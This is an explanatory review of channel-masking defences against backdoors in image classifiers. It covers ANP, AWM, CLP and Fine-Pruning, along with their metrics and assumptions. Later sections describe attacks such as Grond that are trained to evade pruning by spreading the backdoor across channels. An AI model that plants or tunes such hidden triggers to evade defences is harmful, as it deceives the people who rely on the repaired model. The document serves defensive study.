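# Channel-wise pruning masks as a defence against neural-network backdoors: how they are learned, what they assume and where they fail

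## What the defender has, and what a channel mask does

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model classifies ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, the model outputs a target class that the attacker chose in advance. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stop sign that the model classifies as a speed limit when a yellow square is added to the corner of the picture.

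A defender who suspects that a trained model has a backdoor can try to repair it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training on clean images, while pruning removes parts of the network. Channel masking is a form of pruning in which the defender keeps the trained weights fixed and learns a number between 0 and 1 to scale each channel in each convolutional layer. A value of 0 removes the channel.

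Wu and Wang (2021) learned such a mask with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. Chai and Chen (2022) followed with Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM, which some later papers write as "AWN" or "ANW"), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*. Li and co-authors published Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) in 2023. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) introduced Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS) in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*.

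### The defender's position

The defender has downloaded a trained classifier, or paid an outside firm to train one, and has its weights. The survey by Dunnett and colleagues cites an industry poll in which 48.1% of respondents used third-party weights. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled images without triggers, but has no triggered images and no access to the original training process.

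Under the data-poisoning threat model, the attacker can only alter the training data, but under the outsourced-training model, the attacker runs the whole training procedure and can, for instance, train a trigger generator alongside the classifier. The mask methods have to handle the outsourced case because their users see only the finished model.

Chai and Chen add that the defender knows neither the target class nor whether the model has a backdoor. The repair should therefore leave a model without a backdoor about as accurate as before. The defender also has no trigger to test, so they can check accuracy on clean images but not whether the trigger still works.

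The clean set helps the defender more than its size suggests. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. Wu and Wang trained their backdoored models on 90% of the training images and drew the defender's images from the remaining 10%, so the clean set matched the clean training data as closely as any sample could. A defender who gathers images independently cannot count on such a close match.

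The sizes vary a lot between papers. Wu and Wang use 500 images in their main experiments, while Chai and Chen use as few as ten, one per class. In the IMS paper, Dunnett and colleagues test 2, 10 and 100 samples per class (SPC). That is 20 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, but 400 to 20,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### The attacks

Nine attacks recur in tests of these defences. The table follows the classification in the 2024 survey, except for the clean-label row, which follows Wu and Wang's description.

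| Attack | What the attacker does to an image | Same change to every image? | Must the attacker control training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Replaces a few pixels with a patch, such as a 3×3 square | Yes | No |
| Blended | Mixes a second picture or a noise pattern faintly into the whole image | Yes | No |
| SIG ("Signal") | Lays a sinusoidal stripe pattern over the image | Yes | No |
| LF | Adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern | Yes | No |
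| SSBA | Adds a barely visible pattern generated for that image (sample-specific) | No | No |
| Input-aware (IAB) | Adds a small local pattern generated for that image, useless on other images | No | Yes |
| BPP | Coarsens the image's colour values (quantisation) | No | Yes |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | No | Yes |
| Clean-label (CLB) | Puts checkerboards in the four corners of target-class images | Yes | No |

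In most of these attacks the attacker also changes the label, so a picture of a dog with the trigger is labelled "plane" in the training data. A person looking through the data could notice the wrong label. Clean-label attacks avoid this by placing the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. For CLB, the attacker also perturbs those images so that their content is harder to learn, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger. Wu and Wang ran SIG as a clean-label attack too.

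The poisoning ratio measures how much of the training data the attacker has altered. A higher ratio makes the backdoor more dependable but easier to notice. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses five ratios from 0.1% to 10%. Definitions vary slightly. Chai and Chen's 5% means 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas the 2024 survey divides poisoned images by clean ones, which would make the same attack 5.3%. Wu and Wang poison 5% of the images outside the target class for BadNets, which is 4.5% of the whole set, and 80% of the target class for SIG and CLB, which is 8% of the whole set.

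In an all-to-one attack, the attacker wants the model to assign every triggered image to a single class. In an all-to-all attack, the target class depends on the image's true class. Wu and Wang's version sends class *i* to class *i* + 1, and the last class back to the first. Most of the literature, including the IMS paper, concentrates on all-to-one attacks.

### Where the mask goes

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional maps and outputs another. Each of its filters is a small block of weights, typically 3×3 for every input map, that slides across the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sums from one filter form one output map. That map and the filter that produces it are together called a channel, or a "neuron" in several papers.

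Batch normalisation usually comes next. For each channel it subtracts the mean of the channel's values and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. In ordinary use the network falls back on stored averages. Last comes a nonlinearity, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. For channel *k*, with filter $W_k$, incoming maps $h$, scale $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$, the output is

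$$h'_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\gamma_k\,\frac{W_k * h-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k\right),$$

where $*$ is the convolution and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out.) A mask value $m_k\in[0,1]$ can enter at three places:

$$W_k \rightarrow m_kW_k,\qquad \gamma_k \rightarrow m_k\gamma_k,\qquad h'_k \rightarrow m_kh'_k .$$

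The defender can scale the filter weights, the batch-normalisation scale or the finished activation map, and these operations have different effects. For example, if the convolution gives 6 at one position in a channel, and batch normalisation uses a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.5, the normalised value is 1.5 and the output is 3.5. The mask then has the following effects.

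| Position of the mask | Output at m = 1 | At m = 0.5 | At m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter weights, stored mean and deviation | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Filter weights, mean and deviation recomputed | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Batch-normalisation scale | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Activation map | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0 |

The mask in the second row has no effect until it reaches exactly 0, because normalisation undoes any other scaling. Halving the filter, for example, halves the convolution's output, but it also halves the mean and standard deviation used to normalise that output. Wu and Wang encountered this problem and moved both the mask and the perturbations they use to find it onto the batch-normalisation parameters.

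They mask the scale but always keep the shift, to avoid reducing clean accuracy further. A channel they have "removed" may therefore still output a constant, 0.5 in the example. This constant doesn't help the backdoor, because it is the same for every image and so cannot indicate whether a trigger is present.

A mask on the activation map removes the channel's output completely. The IMS paper defines the mask on the filter weights but notes that, in practice, most pruning methods apply it to the activation maps during the forward pass. In residual networks such as ResNet-18, where a shortcut adds a block's input back to its output, masking a channel removes only that channel's own contribution to the sum.

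The defender can use the learned fractions directly as a soft mask, as Chai and Chen do, or round them to 0 and 1 with a threshold to get a hard mask, as Wu and Wang do.

### How many numbers there are to learn

Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18, against about 11 million weights. The CIFAR-10 version of the network accounts for the figure exactly. Its first convolution has 64 channels. Four stages follow, each with four convolutional layers, of width 64, 128, 256 and 512, and from the second stage on each shortcut has a convolution of its own:

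$$64 + 4\cdot 64 + 5\cdot 128 + 5\cdot 256 + 5\cdot 512 = 64+256+640+1{,}280+2{,}560 = 4{,}800.$$

The ten outputs of the final classifier bring the total to 4,810. Those outputs have no batch normalisation, so a mask on its scale has 4,800 values. More than half of these values are in the last stage, where one mask value controls all 4,608 weights of a 3×3 filter spanning 512 incoming maps.

Smaller networks need even fewer mask values. Chai and Chen's small VGG, a plain stack of six convolutional layers, has 448 filters. Their formula gives every weight its own mask value, which would mean learning far more values. In their appendix, however, they replace the convolutional layers with masked ones and count by filter. The 2024 survey also describes the method as learning one value per filter.

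With 500 clean images, a ResNet-18 mask has about ten unknowns per image, compared with about 22,000 for fine-tuning the whole network. There are still more unknowns than images, so the data do not determine the mask uniquely. However, a mask can only turn down existing features, not create new ones, so it has little capacity to memorise the clean set. Fine-tuning has much more capacity, and with few images it may overwrite good features with poor ones.

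Wu and Wang's comparison fits this account. With 500 images, fine-tuning against the Blended attack at a learning rate of 0.01 kept clean accuracy at 92.1% but left the trigger working 47.2% of the time. Doubling the learning rate cut that to 10.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.0%. ANP cut it to 0.5% with clean accuracy at 93.4%. With only 50 images, fine-tuning at either rate left the trigger working almost every time. ANP reduced its success rate to 5.7% on average, but the standard deviation over five runs was 8.9 points and clean accuracy fell to 88.1%.

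The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of unknowns, because ANP also optimises a different objective. Reducing the number of unknowns is not enough to find a backdoor. The original model already classifies the clean set well, so if clean accuracy is the only goal, a mask of all ones is close to optimal. Each method therefore needs a substitute for the missing trigger. ANP perturbs the channels, and AWM searches for a perturbation of the images. All of the methods rely on the backdoor sitting in channels that can be removed with little loss of clean accuracy.

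### Four measures of a repair

Researchers who evaluate a defence know the trigger, because they planted it, and can measure things that a real defender cannot. ACC is accuracy on clean test images. ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. For all-to-one attacks, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines it over the set $D_{nt}$ of test images from the other classes, with $T$ the operation that adds the trigger and $y_t$ the target class:

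$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|\{x\in D_{nt}: f(T(x))=y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|}.$$

Dunnett and colleagues use two further ratios. The accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) is the fraction of clean accuracy that the repair costs. The recovery difference ratio (RDR) asks whether triggered images get their correct labels back:

$$\mathrm{ARR}=1-\frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha_p},\qquad \mathrm{RDR}=1-\frac{\eta_s}{\alpha_p}.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_s$ are clean accuracy before and after the repair, and $\eta_s$ is accuracy on triggered images, measured against their true labels. *BackdoorBench* calls $\eta_s$ robust accuracy. Lower values of ASR, ARR and RDR are better.

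Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes. The backdoored model gets 940 right, and after the repair it gets 893 right. ACC has gone from 94.0% to 89.3%, and ARR is 1 − 0.893/0.940 = 0.05. Now add the trigger to the 900 images outside the target class. The repaired model sends 27 of them to the target class, so ASR is 3%. It gives 677 their true label, which is 75.2%, so RDR is 1 − 0.752/0.940 = 0.20. The other 196 images end up in some third class. By ASR alone the repair looks excellent, yet the trigger still does damage. (About 0.05 of the RDR is only the general loss of accuracy, since both ratios compare against the model before repair.)

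Real defences show the same gap, and it is often wider. Fine-pruning, an older method, removes the least active channels of the last convolutional layer and then fine-tunes the network. In the IMS paper's tests at 10 samples per class, it had a median ASR of 6.0% and a median RDR of 56.1%.

### Two ways of computing ASR

ASR values are not directly comparable across papers. Wu and Wang, like the IMS paper, leave out images that already belong to the target class, as the formula above does, so a perfect repair scores close to 0. Chai and Chen expect a model without a backdoor to score about 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of classes, and count anything below 1.5/*c* as a success (10% and 15% for CIFAR-10). Their expectation makes sense if they include images from the target class, since those make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set and a healthy model should assign them to that class with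 or without a trigger.

In the worked example, suppose the repaired model recognises 89 of the 100 target-class images with the trigger on them. Counting all 1,000 images, ASR is (27 + 89)/1,000, or 11.6%. The model is the same one that scored 3% a moment ago. For a balanced test set the conversion is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}}=\frac{c-1}{c}\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}}+\frac{r}{c},$$

with *r* the share of triggered target-class images that the model still recognises. If *r* is 90%, Chai and Chen's 15% limit corresponds to 6.7% by Wu and Wang's count.

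This matters when comparing published results. For ANP against BadNets, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 500 clean images, Wu and Wang report an ASR of 0.45% and Chai and Chen report 11.15%. Chai and Chen's repaired model has a clean accuracy of 83.4%, and if it recognises triggered target-class images at about that rate, their figure converts to roughly 3%. The remaining difference could easily come from the models, which the two teams trained separately and which had different accuracies before repair (93.7% and 87.8%).

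The ASR threshold for a successful defence also varies. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which proposes a way to train clean models on poisoned data, accepts any ASR under 20%. When the count includes images from the target class, a lower ASR is not always better. Chai and Chen mark AWM as successful against one attack, Trojan-WM, with an ASR of 3.43% using 50 clean images. On a balanced test set, that figure would mean that the repaired model recognises at most about a third of the triggered images that actually belong to the target class.

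## The assumption that a few channels carry the backdoor

A channel mask can repair a model only if the backdoor sits in channels that the model can do without. That condition contains four claims:

1. The backdoor depends on a small share of the channels.
2. The model can lose those channels with little loss of clean accuracy.
3. A defender can find them without a triggered image.
4. Removing a whole channel is the right operation, as opposed to changing single weights or limiting how strongly a channel can respond.

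Papers on pruning often treat these claims as one by speaking of "backdoor neurons", but any of them can be false while the others are true. A backdoor might use only three channels, but the model might also need those channels to recognise dogs. Or the model might not need the three channels for its normal task, but they might behave so normally on clean images that no defender would pick them out.

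### Channels that stay idle on clean images

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned that a network that can learn a backdoor and still classify clean images well must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor may use channels that clean images leave idle. They checked this on a face-recognition model with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. In its last convolutional layer, some channels responded to triggered faces but hardly at all to clean ones.

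In their pruning procedure, the defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, measures clean accuracy after each removal, and stops when it falls below a limit chosen in advance.

Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changes. The defender then removes channels that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender removes channels that clean images activate, clean accuracy drops, and the procedure ends.

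Liu and colleagues tried this on models for faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attacks' success rates had fallen from 99% to 0%, from 77% to 13% and from 98% to 35%. (The traffic-sign attack has no target class and counts any error as a success, so its 35% is closer to an RDR than to an ASR.)

These results support the claim that the model can do without the channels that carry the backdoor, but they are weaker evidence that those channels are few. The backdoor collapsed only after the procedure had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. Many of those were idle, but average activation on clean images cannot distinguish an idle channel from one that responds only to a trigger, so the procedure has to remove both. The defender also cannot tell when the backdoor has been disabled, so they stop pruning only when clean accuracy starts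 to fall.

The method's second step is fine-tuning, which often fails on its own for a related reason. Gradient descent changes a channel's weights only if some training input activates that channel, so fine-tuning on clean data barely changes idle channels. On the speech model, the attack still worked 43.5% of the time after fine-tuning alone, compared with 2.0% after pruning and then fine-tuning.

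### Measuring the backdoor with the trigger in hand

A researcher who planted the trigger can look for the backdoor's channels directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel *k* in layer *l* as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\right\rVert_2,$$

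where $F_k^{(l)}$ maps an image to the channel's output and $T$ adds the trigger. It is the average distance that the trigger moves the channel. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, some layers had a few outlying channels with extremely high values. A defender cannot compute TAC, because it requires the trigger.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that when a backdoor is successful, the trigger pushes an internal layer's activations in a similar direction on different images, while in a model without a backdoor the shift is almost negligible. *UNIT* (2024) compares a ResNet-18's activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images and finds that the triggered images produce much larger activations. But it compares only channels already selected as responsible for the backdoor, so the result doesn't show how many channels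 have such a gap.

A channel can also react strongly to the trigger without the backdoor depending on it, so the test is to remove the channel. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the weights of every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold to zero, and varied the threshold. For all ten of the established attacks they tested this way, some threshold gave high clean accuracy and low ASR. This is the best evidence that ordinary backdoors are in channels the model can do without. They used the trigger to identify the channels, so the result does not depend on a clever search.

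In Wu and Wang's experiments, ANP removed 233 of a ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons (4.8%) to cut the Blended attack's ASR below 1%. The share depends on the architecture. ResNet-18 needed about 5% of its neurons removed before ASR became low, but MobileNet-V2, a more compact network, lost a lot of clean accuracy when more than about 5% were removed. In a five-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ANP removed 560 of 2,000 neurons (28%), and clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.9%. These counts probably overstate the size of the backdoor, since ANP can also remove neurons that aren't part of it. Even so, the assumption that a few channels carry the backdoor fits the convolutional networks much better than the fully connected one.

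### Finding the channels without the trigger

Fine-Pruning's clue is silence on clean images. Later methods look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the network's statistics or weights.

In *Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues study the values in a channel before the nonlinearity. In backdoor channels, the moments of these values (the mean, the variance and so on) differ significantly between clean and poisoned images. One of their two detection methods uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between the distribution of values on clean images and a hypothetical distribution built from poisoned statistics.

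Batch normalisation layers store each channel's mean and variance from training. Suppose a channel's values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 10 and standard deviation 1 on triggered ones, and that 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The mean over the whole training set is then 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. A defender who measures 0 and 1 on the clean set but finds 0.5 and 2.4 stored in the model has detected the trigger's effect without seeing the trigger. However, some channels unrelated to the backdoor also show large differences, and removing them can reduce accuracy on clean images. If the attacker is an outside firm that trained the model, it also supplied the stored statistics, so they may be unreliable.

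Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP), from the paper that introduced TAC, needs no images. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. When a small patch flips a classification, a small change in the image must cause a large change somewhere inside the network, so Zheng and colleagues expect the channels responsible to have high Lipschitz constants.

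The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. Each linear layer can stretch its input by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, $\lVert W\rVert_2$. ReLU never stretches anything, so it adds no factor. Multiplying the factors up to channel *k* of layer *l* gives

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\le\;\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert_2\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2,$$

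where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights that lead into the channel. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender can drop it and compare the first factor alone. For a convolution, Zheng and colleagues reshape the filter into a matrix with one row per incoming map and take its spectral norm $\lVert W_k^{(l)}\rVert_2$ as an approximation. They first merge batch normalisation into the filter, because its scale also stretches the output. CLP then removes channel *k* if

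$$\lVert W_k^{(l)}\rVert_2 > a_l+u\,s_l,$$

where $a_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of these norms within the layer, and $u$ is the only setting.

CLP's pruning rule assumes that few channels carry the backdoor. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie *u* or more standard deviations above the mean. With *u* = 3, CLP can therefore remove at most a tenth of a layer's channels, or 51 out of 512. A backdoor that made many channels equally sensitive would raise the mean and the standard deviation, and therefore the pruning threshold.

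The bound also grows with the size of the weights, so CLP is related to methods that prune by magnitude, such as the one in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024). Xu and colleagues explain that magnitude should be informative because existing attacks give backdoor neurons large weights to guarantee a high ASR. This is compatible with Fine-Pruning's observation, since a channel can have large weights and stay inactive until the trigger appears.

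For ordinary attacks, the defender's difficulty is often in finding the channels, because these clues can miss them. Zheng and colleagues support theirs with a plot for a BadNets backdoor, in which the Lipschitz bound and TAC rise together. In Xu and colleagues' tests, however, CLP left BadNets with an ASR of 49.0%. They also ran RNP, which works from clean images, against twelve established attacks, and four of them kept an ASR above 30%. Removing channels with the known trigger had worked on all ten of the twelve attacks where they tried it, so at least two of the four survivors had removable channels that RNP failed to remove.

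### Early layers and late layers

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. They reasoned that later layers encode the features of earlier ones sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect. Two later experiments support pruning early layers instead.

Wu and Wang trained a small network on MNIST. It had two convolutional layers with 48 channels in total, one fully connected layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. They planted a backdoor in the network and applied ANP to different parts of it.

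| Part masked | Neurons removed | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.34% | 99.99% |
| Convolutional layers | 2 | 99.04% | 0.43% |
| Fully connected layer | 150 | 92.48% | 4.42% |
| All layers | 8 | 99.22% | 0.32% |

Both neurons in the second row came from the second convolutional layer. Removing them weakened the backdoor more than removing 150 neurons deeper in the network, and did far less damage to the model. Wu and Wang conjecture that for a simple trigger, the neurons most related to the backdoor tend to be in shallow layers.

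Chai and Chen ran a finer version of the test on their six-layer VGG. They learned an AWM mask on one convolutional layer at a time, using 100 clean images.

| Layer masked | Filters | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 448 | 95.15% | 5.38% |
| First | 32 | 93.75% | 3.34% |
| Second | 32 | 96.27% | 7.25% |
| Third | 64 | 96.54% | 9.60% |
| Fourth | 64 | 96.98% | 23.71% |
| Fifth | 128 | 97.65% | 47.83% |
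| Sixth | 128 | 97.37% | 60.19% |

These results appear to be for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images in 43 classes, although the paper says CIFAR-10. The figures for the full mask are identical to the paper's result for an all-to-all attack on GTSRB with the same network and number of images. The accuracies also look too high for CIFAR-10, where the same VGG reached only about 86% before any repair. If the dataset is GTSRB, the ASR was 93.2% before masking, so a mask on the sixth layer alone cut it by about a third.

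The trend is steep, but it comes from one attack on one small network, and that attack may exaggerate it. The trigger in the GTSRB experiment is a square patch, which an early layer can detect by its edges. In an all-to-all attack, the wrong answer also depends on the image's true class, so the later layers have to combine the trigger with information about the sign. Separating the two there could be harder than blocking the patch early. However, the first layer gave the lowest clean accuracy as well as the lowest ASR.

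Fine-Pruning's choice of layer can still work in some networks. In a plain feed-forward network, the trigger's effect has to pass through every layer to reach the output, so a defender can interrupt it at any layer where it has its own channels. Xu and colleagues found prominent channels of this kind late in the network, among the 512 in the last stage of ResNet-18. The MNIST and GTSRB results show where the backdoor was easiest to remove in two small models, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance where that will be. Masking every layer avoids having to guess, and in Wu and Wang's experiment it also gave the lowest ASR, with eight neurons removed.

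### Channels that serve both tasks

In the paper that introduced pruning as a defence, Liu and colleagues also gave the first counterexample by training backdoored models in which clean and backdoor behaviour shared the same neurons. In the last convolutional layer of the face model, about 84% of neurons stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image activated the same remaining neurons. In the traffic-sign and speech models, the shared neurons made up 3% and 15% of the layer, respectively.

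The backdoor in these models uses few channels, as masking requires, but those channels are also needed to classify clean inputs, so pruning failed. On the face model, the attack success rate (ASR) did not fall until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On the speech model, pruning until ASR fell to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

Retraining still worked. Clean images activate the shared channels, so fine-tuning can change their weights. After pruning and fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 0% on both the face and speech models, and 36.6% on traffic signs. A mask that keeps the trained weights fixed has no such option. It can only turn a shared channel down, for both tasks at once.

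Liu and colleagues also point out that with ReLU, a backdoor can depend on how strongly neurons respond, not just on which ones do. This is a problem for masks that act on whole channels. A channel might output values between 1 and 3 for a dog's ear and 10 for the trigger. A mask value of 0 removes both signals, and a value of 0.5 halves both and keeps their ratio. Capping the channel at 3 would remove most of the trigger's effect and leave the ear's signal unchanged, but no mask value can do that. The defence in *UNIT* tightens the distribution of activations.

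Chai and Chen raise a different objection, that removing a whole channel discards everything it carries and a small network has few channels to lose. In their tests with 500 clean images against a square-patch attack, ANP lowered clean accuracy from 88.3% to 85.3% on a ResNet-18, but from 85.9% to 63.2% on a small VGG, where the attack still worked 35.8% of the time.

Chai and Chen replaced ANP's channel pruning with soft masks on the weights and changed little else. Against an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, using ten images on a VGG network, clean accuracy rose from 47.1% to 70.8% and attack success rate (ASR) fell from 30.2% to 19.2%. With 500 images, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. The comparison doesn't show whether masking weights is better than masking channels, because the new masks were also no longer rounded to 0 or 1. Their implementation appears to mask by filter, so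 the gain may come from scaling channels partway rather than from treating weights separately. Removing whole channels can also work in a small network. Wu and Wang cleared a BadNets backdoor from MobileNet-V2 that way, without fine-tuning.

### Backdoors with no conspicuous channels

The backdoor in Liu and colleagues' counterexample was still concentrated, but Xu and colleagues trained one, called Grond, to leave no prominent channels. They compared it with twelve established attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ANP and RNP used clean images equal to 1% of the training set, and CLP used none. The table gives ASR for some of these attacks. Adap-Blend is an earlier attack that makes triggered images harder to tell from clean ones by their internal features, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

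| Attack | No defence | After ANP | After CLP | After RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% |
| Grond, 5% poisoning | 98.0% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoning | 92.9% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% |

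The established attacks fail against at least one method in most rows, though the defence sometimes reduces clean accuracy. RNP stops Adap-Blend but lowers clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. Grond survives all three methods, and clean accuracy stays above 91% after each of them, so a defender who could check only clean accuracy would think the repair had worked.

A high ASR after pruning could mean that the methods overlooked the right channels, as RNP must have done with some of the established attacks. To test this, Xu and colleagues repeated the removal using the known trigger, and found that removing the channels with the highest TAC lowered clean accuracy as well. Even with the trigger, they could not cleanly separate the backdoor's channels from those that clean accuracy depends on. For this backdoor, the assumption fails as well as the search. The test is not quite conclusive, because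 TAC scores each channel separately, and some combination of channels or fractional mask values might work better than removing channels in order of TAC.

They also added noise to the batch-normalisation parameters, a test relevant to ANP, which looks for channels that are sensitive to perturbation. At the highest noise level, the backdoored model's clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, while its ASR stayed at 99.7%. Clean accuracy fell similarly in a model without a backdoor, from 94.8% to 82.4%, so the drop did little to show which model had the backdoor. ANP is a stricter test than random noise because it chooses its perturbations to do the most damage, but it too left Grond largely intact.

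When Xu and colleagues trained other attacks in the same way, ASR after ANP rose for all of them. The increase was large for BadNets, Blended and Adap-Blend but small for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP, possibly because the faint triggers in these last three work only if a few channels respond strongly. An attacker must control the training process to plant this kind of backdoor, so it is a threat when training is outsourced but not when the attacker can only poison the data.

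## How Adversarial Neuron Pruning learns its mask

The defender does not have the trigger, so Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs the network instead. Wu and Wang found that small changes to the strength of a backdoored model's channels can make it classify clean images as if they carried the trigger. ANP looks for the channels responsible and removes them.

### Setting off the backdoor without a trigger

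For each channel *k*, Wu and Wang multiply the weights by $1+\delta_k$ and the bias by $1+\xi_k$. The channel's output becomes

$$h'_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^{\top}h+(1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big),$$

where $h$ is the output of the previous layer. They choose all of these factors together so as to raise the model's loss on clean images as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

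Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average classification loss on the clean set, *n* is the number of channels, and $\odot$ applies each channel's factor to all of that channel's parameters. The budget $\epsilon$ limits how much any weight or bias can grow or shrink, so with $\epsilon=0.3$ the limit is 30%. The search resembles the one for adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters an image slightly to cause an error, but it changes the network instead of the images.

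Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor (IAB). Both backdoors targeted the class "plane". For budgets up to 0.3, they took 300 gradient steps of size 0.001 from a random starting point, keeping every factor within the budget. All three models made more errors as the budget grew, but the backdoored models made more than the clean one at every budget. When the backdoored models were wrong, they mostly predicted "plane", while the clean model mainly predicted other classes.

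Two further experiments by Wu and Wang suggest that class imbalance does not explain the second result. A BadNets attacker relabels 5% of the images from the nine other classes as planes, which leaves 7,250 training images labelled "plane" and 4,750 in each other class. A model trained on that mixture might favour "plane" under any perturbation. Wu and Wang therefore trained another clean model on an equally imbalanced dataset, with genuine extra plane images in place of the mislabelled ones. Its error rate under perturbation was almost the same as the first clean model's, and it classified far fewer images as "plane" than the BadNets model did. They also perturbed a model with a SIG backdoor, a clean-label attack that leaves the class sizes equal, and it still misclassified images mostly as the target class.

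*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* explains this using the idle channels that Fine-Pruning looks for. A channel that carries the backdoor outputs roughly 0 on a clean image. If larger weights or a larger bias raise its output above 0, the channel fires without a trigger, and the later layers predict the target class, as they learned to do in training.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, who later built Grond, use the same sensitivity in *BAN* (2024) to detect whether a model has a backdoor. Using 500 clean images, they perturb a suspect CIFAR-10 model for 30 steps with a budget of 0.3 and check whether its errors concentrate in one class. Results from the perturbation alone varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the random starting point. They therefore also learn a mask on the features that enter the final classification layer, so that the features it keeps classify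 clean images well and the rest classify them badly. They then pass only the rest to the perturbed model's classifier, which makes the backdoor's effect easier to see.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, covering three architectures and five attacks. It classified 350 of the 360 correctly (97.2%) and flagged none of the clean ones. In a separate test, the procedure made a four-layer fully connected network classify 3,607 of 5,000 clean images as the target class when the network had a BadNets backdoor, and 419 when it had none. An even spread over the ten classes would be 500 images per class.

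### The objective

ANP has to find the channels behind this sensitivity, and it does so by learning a mask that makes the network hard to disturb. Wu and Wang solve

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\ b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the masked network's ordinary loss on clean images, which keeps the mask from removing channels that classification depends on. The second term is the same network's loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and at the default of 0.2 the perturbed loss gets 80% of the weight. Neither term refers to a target class, so the defender does not have to guess one.

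The defender ultimately wants a hard mask, but a ResNet-18 has about $2^{4{,}810}$ possible hard masks, far too many to search. Wu and Wang therefore let the mask values vary continuously between 0 and 1 and round them at the end.

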